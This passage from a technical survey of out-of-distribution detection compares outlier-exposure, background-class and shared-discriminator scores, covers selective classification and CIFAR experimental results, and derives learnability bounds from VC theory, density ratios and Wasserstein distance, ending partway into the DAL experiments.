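The difference between the scores appears in the five-cell example once the ID data have classes. Suppose there are two classes, and that the class is certain in cells A and C but both are equally likely in B. With λ = 1, the ideal scores are as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_in | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| P_aux | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
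| s1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0 | undefined |
| s2 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0 | undefined |
| s3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | undefined |

An input in B is three times as probable under the ID distribution as under the surrogate distribution, while an input in C is four times as probable under the surrogate distribution as under the ID distribution. Both s1 and s2 rank B above C, but OE ranks C above B and gives B the same score as D, where no ID data fall.

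Suppose half the test outliers are in C and half are in D. The AUROC is 97.5% for s1 and s2 but only 75% for s3. No choice of λ fixes this, because s3 is always 0.5 in B and above 0.5 in C. The order under s2 depends on λ. B and C tie at λ = 0.3, and below that s2 puts C first, as s3 does. Only the order under s1 is unaffected by λ.

In E, all three scores are 0 divided by 0, which matches the earlier observation that the objective doesn't constrain the network there. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend surrogates whose distribution covers every possible input. This fully solves the problem in the toy example, because if even 1% of surrogates fell in E, s1 and s2 would be 0 there and the ideal detector would flag inputs from E. For images, including a small fraction of uniform noise images among the surrogates satisfies the recommendation in theory, but the noise experiment shows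 that such coverage can help very little with a finite sample.

### Should a detector reject doubtful ID inputs?

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the weakness of s3 with one-euro coins. A classifier has to name the country that issued a coin from a photograph of one side. The national side identifies the country, but the common side is the same for every country, and half the photographs show it. The best prediction for those photographs is 1/K for each country. The surrogate outliers are poker chips, and OE trains the network to predict 1/K for each country on them too. OE's score therefore can't separate the common side of a coin from a poker chip, even though they look nothing alike and the training data contain plenty of both. With a background class, s1 is 1 for the common side and 0 for the chip, and s2 is 1/K for the common side and 0 for the chip.

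That is a defect if the job is to spot things that aren't coins, but less clearly so if the job is to avoid naming the wrong country, because a guess from the common side is nearly always wrong. The second job is called selective classification, where a classifier may decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) study the two jobs together in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*.

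They assign a cost c_in to rejecting an ID input, c_out to accepting an outlier, and the remaining 1 − c_in − c_out to accepting an ID input and giving it the wrong class. The optimal rule rejects x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − m(x)) + c_out · P_test(x)/P_in(x) > c_in

The left side adds the risk of a wrong class to the risk that the input is an outlier. If c_out is zero, only m(x) matters, which is the classical rule for selective classification. If c_in and c_out sum to 1, misclassification carries no penalty and only the density ratio matters. In every other case a detector needs both quantities, so neither an ordinary classifier's confidence nor s1 is enough alone.

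An ordinary classifier's confidence can be useless for detecting outliers, even when they are closely related to the ID data. Narasimhan and colleagues consider a case where the outliers belong to one additional class, not seen in training, and all the known classes are equally probable at every input. The classifier's ideal confidence is then the same at every input, however likely the unknown class is, so any threshold on it either accepts everything or rejects everything.

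Where do s2 and s3 stand in these terms? Suppose that operators can reject only a limited share of all inputs, that a wrong class costs 1, and that an accepted outlier costs v. Suppose also that the surrogates match the real outliers and that λ matches their frequency. The expected cost of accepting x is

p(i|x) · (1 − m(x)) + (1 − p(i|x)) · v

The operators should reject the inputs for which this expression is highest. With v = 1, it equals 1 − s2(x), so s2 is the ideal score when accepting an outlier is as bad as predicting a wrong class. With v = 1 − 1/K, it equals 1 − s3(x), so OE's score, s3, is ideal when accepting an outlier is slightly less bad than that. The 1/K reduction comes from OE's uniform target. Training toward this target has the same effect on average as giving each surrogate outlier a random class label, and any prediction matches a random label one time in K.

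With only two classes, the discount is half. In an equal mixture of ID data and outliers, cell B contains 0.3 parts ID data, half of it misclassified, and 0.1 parts outliers. Cell C contains 0.1 parts ID data, all classified correctly, and 0.4 parts outliers. At v = 0.5, the expected loss per accepted input is 0.5 in B and 0.4 in C, so the detector should reject B first. At v = 1, it is 0.625 in B and 0.8 in C, so the detector should reject C first. The order changes when v is about 0.68.

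The reversal is therefore correct for some error penalties, but it is hard to imagine wanting those penalties. In the diagnosis system from the beginning, confidently treating an unknown disease as a known one is presumably at least as bad as confusing two known diseases. The reply from selective classification supports the idea of marking down doubtful ID inputs, and it supports s2 better than s3. It also shows that the choice between s2 and s3 rarely matters, because the discount is 1% with 100 classes and 0.1% with 1,000. The difference between s1 and either of them doesn't shrink this way as the number of classes grows.

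Narasimhan and colleagues' method estimates m(x) and the density ratio with separate losses and puts both into the optimal rule, so that users can choose the costs. They tested it on CIFAR-100 with v = 3 and two surrogate collections, each with five kinds of test outlier. They measured the average cost of mistakes among accepted inputs across different rejection rates. Their method had a lower cost than OE in eight of the ten cases, an equal cost in one and a higher cost in one, but the averages were close, at 0.252 for their method and 0.262 for OE.

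When the training outliers came from the same source as the test outliers, the averages over seven sources were 0.213 and 0.249. This larger gap doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because 90% of the supposed outliers in that experiment were ID images and the new method, unlike OE, corrects for such contamination.

In the ten mismatched cases, a version of the rule that took its outlier score from a network trained only on ID data averaged 0.238, better than both. This complicates the case for training on outliers at all. The optimal rule depends on a density ratio, and Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the result to poor estimates of that ratio when the training outliers differ from the test outliers.

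### How the methods compare in practice

If the theory holds in practice, detectors with the same ideal score should perform alike even when their training losses differ. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained most of them with the same architecture, schedule and surrogate outliers, which came from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. They also included their own method, the shared discriminator, in which a classifier and a binary discriminator share every layer except the last. The table gives their 2022 results as mean FPR95 over kinds of outliers absent from training, seven for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100.

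| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | top class probability | 53.01 | 67.57 |
| Outlier exposure | s3 | 15.20 | 35.03 |
| Energy training | s1 | 18.59 | 35.91 |
| Background class | s1 | 18.83 | 31.14 |
| Background class | s2 | 16.52 | 33.32 |
| Shared discriminator | s1 | 19.56 | 31.86 |
| Shared discriminator and classifier | s2 | 16.00 | 33.01 |
| Shared discriminator and classifier | s3 | 16.06 | 33.06 |

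Training on surrogates at all makes a far greater difference than which method is used. When three further combinations of ID data and surrogates are included, the plain classifier averages 60.83, while OE, the background class and the shared discriminator all average between 18.35 and 19.62, whichever score they use.

On CIFAR-10 the score seems to matter more than the training method. The three detectors with s1 are within one point of each other, as are the two with s2, and every detector with s2 or s3 does better than every detector with s1. Over five training runs, OE averaged 15.49 (standard deviation 0.32), the combination with s3 averaged 16.35 (0.41), and the shared discriminator alone averaged 20.45 (0.49). The disadvantage of s1 is much larger than the variation between runs, while OE's lead over the combination is small.

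The pattern is different on CIFAR-100, where the two best detectors use s1, but so does the worst of those trained on surrogates. For energy training, Bitterwolf and colleagues only fine-tuned an existing classifier for ten epochs instead of following the common schedule, and this may explain some of the method's deficit.

These results are consistent with the optimality of s1, which holds only when the test outliers come from P_aux. On new OpenImages photographs, which do come from P_aux, the shared discriminator for CIFAR-10 missed 0.04% and OE missed 3.46%. For other outliers, the theory gives no reason to prefer either method. Class information might help because it doesn't depend on the surrogates. An outlier that the discriminator misclassifies as ID may still not resemble any particular class. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 as the safest choice when the outliers are unknown,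 though they leave open whether s3 could be fundamentally better in some situations.

They also compared sharing a network between the discriminator and the classifier with using two entirely separate networks. On CIFAR-10, sharing reduced the discriminator's mean FPR95 from 23.49 to 19.56, and reduced the mean FPR95 of the discriminator and classifier combined through s3 from 21.40 to 16.06. On CIFAR-100, the discriminator alone improved only slightly, from 32.50 to 31.86, but the combination improved from 41.94 to 33.06.

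Most of the gain from sharing comes from a better discriminator. When Bitterwolf and colleagues paired the shared discriminator with a separately trained plain classifier, the CIFAR-10 result was 15.96, as good as full sharing. Learning the classes apparently makes the network learn features that also help to recognize outliers, which an easy two-way task wouldn't require. Sharing also helps the classifier somewhat. On CIFAR-10, the confidence of the shared classifier alone had an FPR95 of 29.34, compared with 53.01 for the plain one, although its loss never involved outliers. On CIFAR-100, the shared classifier had almost no advantage.

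A separate discriminator output can also be trained on ID images without class labels, because its loss depends only on whether an image is ID, whereas OE's classification loss requires class labels. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images had labels, OE's FPR95 rose to 86.41, while the shared discriminator, which also trained on the unlabeled ID images, reached 28.43.

### Do uniform targets remove too much?

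The ideal solution of OE makes uniform predictions on inputs that are certain to be outliers. Wan and colleagues argue that this discards useful resemblances between outliers and ID classes, so AOE uses the network's own softened prediction as the target. The derivation of s3 somewhat weakens the theoretical part of this argument but doesn't refute it, because the argument is about how training shapes the network.

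Uniform targets shrink the distinctions between classes, and a softened target shrinks them less. For the uniform target, the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw output z_k is f_k − 1/K, where f_k is the predicted probability of class k and K is the number of classes. A small training step therefore reduces the difference between any two raw outputs by an amount proportional to the difference between their probabilities.

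Wan and colleagues argue that shrinking them too far hurts detection. They measure separation as the average score of ID data minus that of outliers, and derive an upper bound on it. The bound depends on the gap between an input's two largest raw outputs. One term falls as the average gap on outliers grows, and another falls as the gaps vary more between outliers. They interpret the bound as a trade-off in which excessive shrinking reduces the separation.

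But if the network's predictions on outliers are exactly uniform, the gap is zero for every outlier, so both terms are at their most favorable and the main part of the bound is at its largest. This is expected, because a maximum softmax probability can't be lower than 1/K. Uniform predictions on outliers could reduce the separation only by damaging the scores of ID data or by generalizing badly to new outliers, and the bound doesn't describe how either would happen.

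In a second derivation, a softened target is closer than a uniform one to the "true relationship" between an outlier and the ID classes. But the proof represents this relationship as the network's own prediction plus a little random noise, so a target made from that same prediction is almost certain to be closer.

AOE also keeps uniform predictions as a goal. Its objective for outliers has one term that pulls the softened prediction toward uniform and another that pulls the actual prediction toward the softened one. Both terms are zero when the actual prediction is uniform, so the ideal output for an input that is certainly an outlier is the same as OE's, although AOE pushes the prediction toward it more gently.

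That route could still lead to better features, and the results are fairly consistent. Adding the softened targets to three other variants of OE lowered the average FPR95 for both near and far outliers on all three ID datasets. The targets also helped when the score was energy rather than the maximum softmax probability, lowering FPR95 for far outliers on CIFAR-100 from 50.59 to 39.26.

The evidence that preserved resemblance explains the improvement is mixed. As a control, Wan and colleagues gave surrogates random soft labels, which contain no information about resemblance. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 for far outliers was 54.82 with uniform labels, 50.19 with random soft labels and 46.12 with AOE (with its target and network trained jointly). Random soft labels achieved about half the improvement, though the standard deviations of two to four points make the fraction uncertain. On CIFAR-10 the control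 favors the resemblance explanation, since FPR95 for far outliers was slightly worse with random soft labels (14.04) than with uniform labels (13.13), and AOE reached 10.62.

The gains are also hard to attribute to resemblance to ID classes, which should matter most for near outliers. On CIFAR-100, the large gain over OE was for far outliers. Nearly four fifths of it came from house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 51.84 to 24.72, with a standard deviation of 9.80 between runs. House numbers don't look much like any CIFAR-100 class. One could answer that the relevant resemblance is between surrogates and ID classes, and that the better features learned from those surrogates help with all outliers. Two of the other variants give this view some support, since they improved on near outliers by 3.12 and 5.63 points.

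Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments with λ offer a rough independent check. A smaller λ pushes predictions less strongly toward uniform, so if OE flattened them too much, reducing λ should help. On CIFAR-10, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 improved OE's mean FPR95 slightly, from 15.20 to 14.34. On CIFAR-100, where there are many more resemblances to preserve, the same change worsened it from 35.03 to 52.35, and raising λ from 1 to 2 improved it to 33.25. The check is rough because a smaller λ weakens everything the network learns from surrogates, including what helps.

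The size of the gain also depends on the architecture. The large CIFAR-100 gain is for a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network. With a WideResNet, the type Bitterwolf and colleagues used for their CIFAR experiments, OE's FPR95 for far outliers was already 36.30, and AOE lowered it to 35.04.

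## Learnability when outlier samples are given

Surrogate outliers provide evidence about how often a detector misses outliers, which ID data alone cannot provide. How well this evidence predicts misses on the outliers encountered in use depends on where the surrogates fall and which detection rules the learner can choose from.

The learner now has n independent examples from P_in and m from P_aux. It picks a rule from a hypothesis class, and each rule accepts or flags every input. *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) treats this as Neyman–Pearson classification, where the goal is to find a rule with the lowest possible miss rate on test outliers among those with a false-alarm rate of at most a. Because a is fixed, this goal does not depend on π, the share of outliers in use. The paper's set-up also includes a sample of real test outliers, which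 may be empty and is empty here.

The learner can measure false alarms on its ID examples and misses on its surrogates, but it can't measure the quantity of interest, the miss rate under P_test.

### Surrogates that match the test outliers

If P_aux equals P_test, the task is ordinary two-class learning, and the standard VC bound applies to each of the two samples. In the form that Kalan and Kpotufe use, for a class of VC dimension d (at least 3), the false-alarm rate of every rule in the class is within

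Δ(n) = √(32 · (d · ln n + ln(8/δ)) / n)

of its rate on the n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same is true of miss rates, with m in place of n.

A simple learner can exploit this. It discards every rule that flags more than a share a + Δ(n) of the ID examples, and from the rest it picks the one that misses the fewest surrogates. The best rule that respects the limit a survives the first step, because its measured false-alarm rate is at most Δ(n) too high. The chosen rule misses no more surrogates in training than that best rule does, and each of the two measured miss rates is off by at most Δ(m). So, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

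false-alarm rate ≤ a + 2Δ(n)

miss rate ≤ lowest miss rate possible under the limit a + 2Δ(m)

This follows from standard theory without a theorem specific to outliers. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a bound for mismatched distributions, with a similar VC term plus terms for the differences between the distributions. These extra terms are zero when the distributions match.

The guarantee is loose. For straight lines in a plane (d = 3) and δ = 0.05, a million examples give Δ ≈ 0.039, so the false-alarm rate could exceed its limit by almost 8 percentage points. Things are much better if the class contains a perfect rule. If the learner finds a rule with no training errors, another standard bound puts its true miss rate below

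(2/m) · (d · log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ))

which is just under 1% for 10,000 surrogates. For large neural networks, neither bound is of any use. With a VC dimension in the millions and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, both are far above 100%.

Still, outlier samples make the problem much easier than learning from ID data alone. In the example where every outlier was the same unknown integer, a single outlier now identifies it. In the example where outliers fell between ID data and the rules could only accept intervals, no interval is perfect even with outlier samples, but a learner with matched surrogates can get arbitrarily close to the best interval for a given false-alarm limit. With matched surrogates, finite VC dimension guarantees uniform learnability for any P_in and P_test, even if they overlap.

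### The density-ratio bound

When P_aux and P_test differ, false alarms are no harder to control than before, because the ID examples still come from the right distribution. Misses need an assumption. Suppose that P_test never exceeds B times P_aux, meaning that for every set S of inputs,

P_test(S) ≤ B · P_aux(S)

For distributions with densities, this says that the density ratio P_test/P_aux is at most B. Now let S be the set of inputs that a rule accepts. Then P_test(S) is its miss rate on test outliers and P_aux(S) is its miss rate on surrogates, so

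miss rate on test outliers ≤ B · miss rate on surrogates

*Help Me Help You* (2024) gives the counterpart for ordinary classification. If the density ratio is at most C and the class contains a rule that is optimal at every input, the excess error on the new distribution is at most C times the excess error on the old one.

Coverage is rarely complete. If the inequality holds only inside some region, and a share κ of test outliers falls outside it, the rule could miss all of those, so the bound becomes

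miss rate on test outliers ≤ B · miss rate on surrogates + κ

Suppose a detector misses 1% of surrogates. With B = 10 and κ = 0, it misses at most 10% of test outliers. With B = 1,000, the bound is 1,000%, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing at most 10% would then require a surrogate miss rate of 0.01%. For lines in a plane, when some line separates the classes perfectly, the bound above then requires about 1.4 million surrogates instead of 10,000.

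The region in the bound can be chosen freely, and enlarging it lowers κ but can raise B. Suppose the ratio is at most 10 for 95% of test outliers and as high as 1,000 for the other 5%. If the surrogate miss rate is 1%, leaving the 5% out of the region gives the better bound, 10 × 1% + 5% = 15%. If it is 0.001%, including them is better, because the bound is then 1,000 × 0.001% = 1%.

The bound can be exact. For example, if 1% of surrogates are X-rays, the rest are ordinary photographs, and every test outlier is an X-ray of the same sort, then B = 100. A detector that flags all the photographs and accepts all the X-rays misses every test outlier, even though its average miss rate on the surrogates is only 1%.

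Although the surrogates include X-rays, whether a learner can avoid this outcome depends on the class of rules available to it. If those rules can flag photographs or X-rays but not both, a learner that minimizes surrogate misses will flag photographs, even though the class contains a perfect rule for the outliers that matter, and more surrogates wouldn't help. *Domain adaptation* (2012) proves a general result of this kind for ordinary classification. When the density ratio is bounded, data from one distribution can sometimes replace data from another, but if the learner has to choose its output from a predefined class, in some cases every learner needs data from the target distribution. The bound has the same limitation. It multiplies the surrogate miss rate by B, so if overlap with ID data keeps that rate at 5% or more, then with B = 10 the bound can't guarantee a miss rate below 50% on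 the real outliers, whatever the sample size.

In the five-cell example, B is 1.25 for the C–D outliers. A detector that flags only D misses 50% of surrogates, so the bound limits missed C–D outliers to 62.5%. The actual figure is 50%. For the E outliers, κ = 1 and the bound gives no useful limit. A detector that flags C, D and E still catches all the E outliers, so a detector can succeed without coverage. The next example shows how training on surrogates can produce such a detector.

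### Catching outliers that the surrogates don't cover

Suppose ID data is spread evenly over a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin of a plane. Each rule accepts every point on one side of a straight line and flags every point on the other. Any half-plane that contains the origin contains at least half the disk, so a rule with a false-alarm rate below 50% must accept the origin.

A learner can't determine from ID data alone which side to flag. Suppose the outliers are either all at (3, 0) or all at (−3, 0). A half-plane that contains both points also contains the origin, so any half-plane rule with a false-alarm rate below 50% misses at least one of them. The ID data are the same in both cases, so the learner can only guess which point to flag. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024) cites Natarajan's 1987 proof of the general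 result that half-planes are not learnable from examples of only one label.

Now add surrogates, scattered symmetrically within a distance of 1 from (3, 0). A line that leaves (3, 0) on the accepted side leaves at least half the surrogates there too. A rule with a surrogate miss rate below 50% therefore flags (3, 0), and if its false-alarm rate is also below 50%, two more verdicts follow:

- It flags (10, 0). Otherwise the accepted half-plane would contain both the origin and (10, 0), and with them (3, 0), which lies between.
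- It accepts (−3, 0). Otherwise it would flag both (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and with them the origin.

The bound for perfect rules guarantees that 150 examples of each kind are enough to bring both error rates below 50% with a probability of at least 90%. Once both rates are below 50%, the detector catches every outlier at (10, 0) and misses every outlier at (−3, 0), though the surrogates cover neither point. κ is 1 and the density-ratio bound is the same in both cases.

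The rules that cause no false alarms and flag (3, 0) all agree in two regions outside the disk. Both regions lie between the two lines through (3, 0) that just touch the disk. Every such rule flags all points in the wedge that widens beyond (3, 0). At a horizontal distance of 10 from the origin, this wedge extends about 2.5 units above and below the horizontal axis. Every such rule accepts all points between the lines on the far side of the disk. Elsewhere outside the disk, at (0, 5) for instance, some of these rules accept and others flag, so the verdict depends on which rule the learner picks.

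These results all depend on the hypothesis class as well as the data, because other classes extrapolate differently from the same ID disk and surrogates. The table assumes a rule that accepts the whole disk and flags (3, 0).

| Rules in the class | Verdict at (10, 0) | Verdict at (−3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept one side of a line | flag | accept |
| Accept a disk centered on the origin | flag | flag |
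| Flag a single disk of radius 1, anywhere | accept | accept |
| Any rule at all | undetermined | undetermined |

The classes in the top three rows have a VC dimension of 3 or less, so they are easy to learn from matched outliers. VC dimension limits the number of examples a learner needs, but it does not affect the direction in which the rules extrapolate from the surrogates. Lee and colleagues' small network behaved like the class in the second row, giving near-uniform predictions far outside the square that contained its training outliers.

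For ordinary classification, *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) also takes the class of classifiers into account. It measures the difference between two distributions by comparing the errors that classifiers in a fixed class make under each, and shows that this measure determines the limits of transfer.

### Theorems that build coverage in

Published guarantees for learning with auxiliary outliers tend to assume that these outliers cover the region where real outliers can appear, or to rely on constructing outliers that do. *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers that must also recognize inputs from unknown classes. It introduces an auxiliary distribution that has the same ID data and correct labels as the real distribution, and that puts some probability wherever the real one does. It also assumes that the hypothesis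 class is rich enough to separate outliers from ID data perfectly over the whole input space, and that any rule in the class can be combined with this separation. Under these assumptions, every rule that minimizes the auxiliary risk also minimizes the real risk.

Unlike the density-ratio bound, that statement has no factor B, because it concerns exact minimizers. If a rule misses no outliers under the auxiliary distribution, it misses none under the real one either, because B times zero is zero for any B. A rule learned from finite data only comes close to the minimum, so the size of the ratio matters again. Fang and colleagues show that their learner's error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, up to a remainder that can be made small. But their definition of learnability lets the required sample size depend on the distribution, so B can still be large.

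One method draws auxiliary examples from a simple distribution, by default uniform over a network's features, and uses estimated density ratios to decide which ones resemble in-distribution (ID) data. In a toy experiment with two crescent-shaped classes, accuracy approached 100% at about 15,000 training examples, and the error stayed between 0.5/√n and 8/√n. The unknown inputs in that test were also uniformly distributed, so the auxiliary examples covered them about as well as possible.

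Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, explain what goes wrong when a detector trains on no outliers except a known sample. In their example, the known sick patients all have high blood pressure. The detector then classifies a patient with very low blood pressure as healthy, because such readings are rare among healthy patients but even rarer among the known sick ones. This is the same failure as with the outlier at (−3, 0), except that it depends on densities instead of straight lines.

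Suppose healthy readings follow a bell curve centered at 120 and known sick readings follow one centered at 160, each with a standard deviation of 10. The healthy density is about 3,000 times the sick density at 120 and about 26 billion times at 80. A detector that has learned the density ratio perfectly therefore rates a reading of 80 as more likely to be normal than a reading of 120.

As a remedy, Lau and colleagues propose adding synthetic outliers spread uniformly over the whole input space. If a tenth of the training outliers are uniform between 0 and 300, the ratio at 120 is still above 100, but at 80 it drops to about 0.04, so the detector flags that reading. They prove that a neural network of suitable size, trained on ID data against this mixture, converges to the best possible classifier at the optimal rate, and they describe this as the first such guarantee for training with known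 outliers.

They also argue that uniform outliers make the problem smoother. When ID data and known outliers touch without overlapping, the ideal output jumps from 1 to −1 at the border, and no continuous function can match it. Adding uniform outliers removes the jump. But this is needed more for their method of proof than for learning itself. In the matched case, the VC bound holds with or without a jump, and the half-planes above can represent one.

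The guarantee applies to the mixture used in training, and extending it to the test outliers again requires the density-ratio bound B. If a share u of the training outliers is uniform, and the density of P_test is at most M times the uniform density, then B is at most M/u. This is finite for any bounded density, but M grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If the test outliers are spread evenly over half the range of each of ten features, M is 2^10 = 1,024. With u = 0.5, B could be as high as 2,048, and a detector that misses 1% of the training outliers would then have no guarantee on the test outliers.

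Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors trained with and without labeled outliers. Training with the labels improved detection of some kinds of test outlier and worsened it for others. They also prove a finite-sample theorem that gives how many labeled examples, including real test outliers, are enough to estimate the difference between two detectors' catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. The theorem applies to evaluating detectors and doesn't guarantee that training on outliers that differ from the test outliers will work.

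### Regions without any data

Coverage and a restricted hypothesis class are two ways to connect surrogates with test outliers. Without either, learning is impossible in the worst case. As cell E showed, surrogates don't determine how to treat a region they never reach, a problem Kalan and Kpotufe also point out.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove the same observation for ordinary classification in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. If closely spaced points on a line are numbered, and training examples fall only on the odd points while test inputs fall only on the even ones, then two labelings can agree on every odd point and disagree on every even one. Any rule the learner chooses has test errors under the two labelings that add up to 1, so it does no better than a coin flip on at least one of them. This holds even though the learner in their setting also has an unlabeled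 sample of the test inputs.

The argument has to be modified for outlier detection, because ID data come from P_in both in training and in use. When there are only a few cells, flagging every cell that holds no ID examples still works, as it did for the E outliers. The impossibility arises only when there are far more cells than examples.

Suppose there are 2N cells. A random half of them hold the ID data, spread evenly, and the other half hold the test outliers, also spread evenly. The surrogates all fall somewhere else. Any rule is allowed, so each cell can be accepted or flagged separately. The n ID examples reveal at most n of the N ID cells, and the learner has no way to tell the remaining ID cells from outlier cells. If it accepts a share q of the cells where it has seen nothing, then on average over the possible arrangements

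miss rate = q

false-alarm rate ≥ (1 − q) · (1 − n/N)

With N ID cells and n examples, there must be some arrangement for which the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 1 − n/N. For a million ID cells and 10,000 examples, that is 99%, while a detector that accepts everything without looking at any data gets 100%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of surrogates, so collecting more of them can't lower it.

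When the surrogates match the test outliers, B = 1. With m surrogates drawn from the N outlier cells, the same calculation then gives a sum of at least the smaller of 1 − n/N and 1 − m/N. With 10,000 examples of each kind, that is still 99%. Perfect coverage helps only when the samples come from a good share of the cells. This is consistent with the VC bound, since the class of all rules on 2N cells has a VC dimension of 2N. Coverage ensures that a low miss rate on surrogates carries over to test outliers, but reaching a low miss rate with a realistic number of surrogates requires a class that generalizes from one cell to another.

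Kalan and Kpotufe handle uncovered regions by considering only rules that flag every point where P_in has zero density. In the 2N cells, every such rule catches all test outliers. But a learner can apply this restriction only if it can identify where P_in has zero density, which it can't do when n is much smaller than N.

Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that, for ordinary classification, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the input space grows. This holds even under strong assumptions about how the training and target distributions are related, and even when a small class contains a perfect rule. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabeled inputs from the target distribution, and the number of labeled examples needed drops to what the VC dimension requires.

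## Error bounds from the distance between surrogate and test outliers

The density-ratio bound doesn't account for how far a test outlier is from the surrogates. The ratio is infinite for any test outlier outside the support of P_aux, whether it differs from some surrogate by one pixel or resembles nothing in the training data. Wang and colleagues instead measure how far the surrogates would have to move to become the test outliers. Their bound is finite even when the surrogates and test outliers don't overlap, but it requires a limit on how quickly the network's loss can change from one input to another.

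### The cost of moving one distribution onto another

The measure comes from the theory of optimal transport, which Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, introduce with the problem of moving ore from mines to factories as cheaply as possible. Here P_aux plays the part of the mines and P_test the factories. A transport plan specifies how much probability to move from each input x to each input x′, and moving one unit costs the distance c(x, x′). The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

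W = lowest average of c(x, x′) over all plans that turn P_aux into P_test

Suppose the five cells of the earlier example lie in a row, one unit apart. Matching the surrogates to the C–D outliers only requires moving a probability of 0.1 from B to C, so W is 0.1. Matching them to the E outliers requires moving 0.1 by three cells, 0.4 by two and 0.5 by one, so W is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.6. If E were ten units further away, W would be 11.6, but the density ratio would be infinite at either distance. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set, would also be the same at either distance, because it equals 1 whenever the supports are disjoint.

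### From distance to expected loss

Wang and colleagues penalize surrogates with the Kullback–Leibler version of the OE loss, which is zero for a uniform prediction. Their bound assumes that this loss is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it differs by at most L · c(x, x′) between any two inputs. The cheapest transport plan pairs surrogates with test outliers. In each pair, the loss on the test outlier exceeds the loss on the surrogate by at most L times the distance between them. Averaging over all pairs gives

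expected loss on test outliers ≤ expected loss on surrogates + L · W

Multiplying by λ and adding the ID loss turns the right-hand side into the OE objective plus λLW. Training minimizes that objective on a finite sample, so with high probability the trained network satisfies

ID loss + λ · test-outlier loss ≤ lowest achievable (ID loss + λ · surrogate loss) + λLW + sampling error

The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n + 1/√m for n ID examples and m surrogate outliers, if the losses and the network's weights are bounded.

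A low expected loss also limits the miss rate. With ten classes, any prediction with a top probability of at least 0.91 has an outlier loss of at least 1.85. If a detector accepts only inputs with such predictions, and the expected loss on test outliers is 0.185, the detector accepts at most 10% of the test outliers.

### Training against the worst nearby distribution

Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), a method from Wang and colleagues, prepares a detector for test outliers that differ from the surrogates by considering every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of P_aux. It minimizes the ID loss plus λ times the highest expected outlier loss in this ball. Wang and colleagues rejected balls based on f-divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because these contain only distributions with the same support as the surrogate sample, so training could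 reweight the surrogates but not add new outliers.

Searching over all distributions in the ball directly is infeasible. A duality theorem replaces that search with a separate search for each surrogate:

highest expected loss in the ball = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + average over surrogates x of max over x′ of [loss(x′) − γ · c(x, x′)] }

The number γ is a penalty per unit of distance that a surrogate is moved. Suppose the loss rises by 0.5 per unit in one direction, without limit. If γ is above 0.5, moving a surrogate adds more penalty than loss, and if γ is below 0.5, the loss minus the penalty grows without limit. The minimum is therefore at γ = 0.5, and the worst expected loss is the surrogates' average loss plus 0.5ρ.

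In practice, DAL moves the surrogates' features, the numbers that the network passes to its last layer, instead of their pixels. Each training step has four parts:

1. The network computes the features of a batch of surrogates, and the algorithm adds a tiny random displacement p to each.
2. Ten steps of gradient ascent adjust p to increase the outlier loss minus γ times the size of p (the sum of its absolute values).
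3. The price γ rises if the average displacement exceeds ρ, and falls otherwise.
4. The network's weights take one step that lowers the loss on ID data and on the displaced surrogates.

If W exceeds ρ, P_test lies outside the ball, but part of the way toward it lies inside. A mixture that takes a share ρ/W from P_test and the rest from P_aux is at distance ρ from P_aux and W − ρ from P_test. Training covers this mixture, so the Lipschitz argument has to bridge only the remaining distance:

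ID loss + λ · test-outlier loss ≤ lowest achievable worst-case loss + λL · max(W − ρ, 0) + sampling error

With L = 0.5, λ = 1 and W = 0.8, the distance term for OE is 0.40. With ρ = 0.5, it falls to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the other terms were negligible, the limit on the miss rate in the ten-class example would fall from 22% to 8%.

The other terms also matter, because a larger ρ makes the worst case worse and so raises the lowest achievable loss. By the same Lipschitz argument, that loss can rise by as much as λLρ, which is 0.25 here and would cancel the whole gain. As long as ρ is at most W, DAL's total is never higher than OE's (apart from sampling error), but it is lower only if the loss around the surrogates rises more slowly than the maximum rate L. Once ρ exceeds W, the distance term is zero, and increasing ρ further can only raise the total.

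The drawback becomes severe if the ball reaches the ID data, because the model is then trained to make both confident and uniform predictions on the same inputs. With ten classes and λ = 1, the best compromise gives the correct class a probability of 0.55, and the total loss can't fall below 1.05. This is a particular problem for near outliers. If they lie close to the ID data and far from the surrogates, a ball large enough to include them nearly includes the ID data too.

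### What DAL achieved in experiments

In their 2023 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet on ID images alone and then fine-tuned it with surrogates from 80 Million Tiny Images. They tested it on house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes, with the maximum softmax probability as the score. The table gives the average FPR95 over these five outlier sets. KNN+ is an ID-only method that scores an input by its distance to training examples in feature space.

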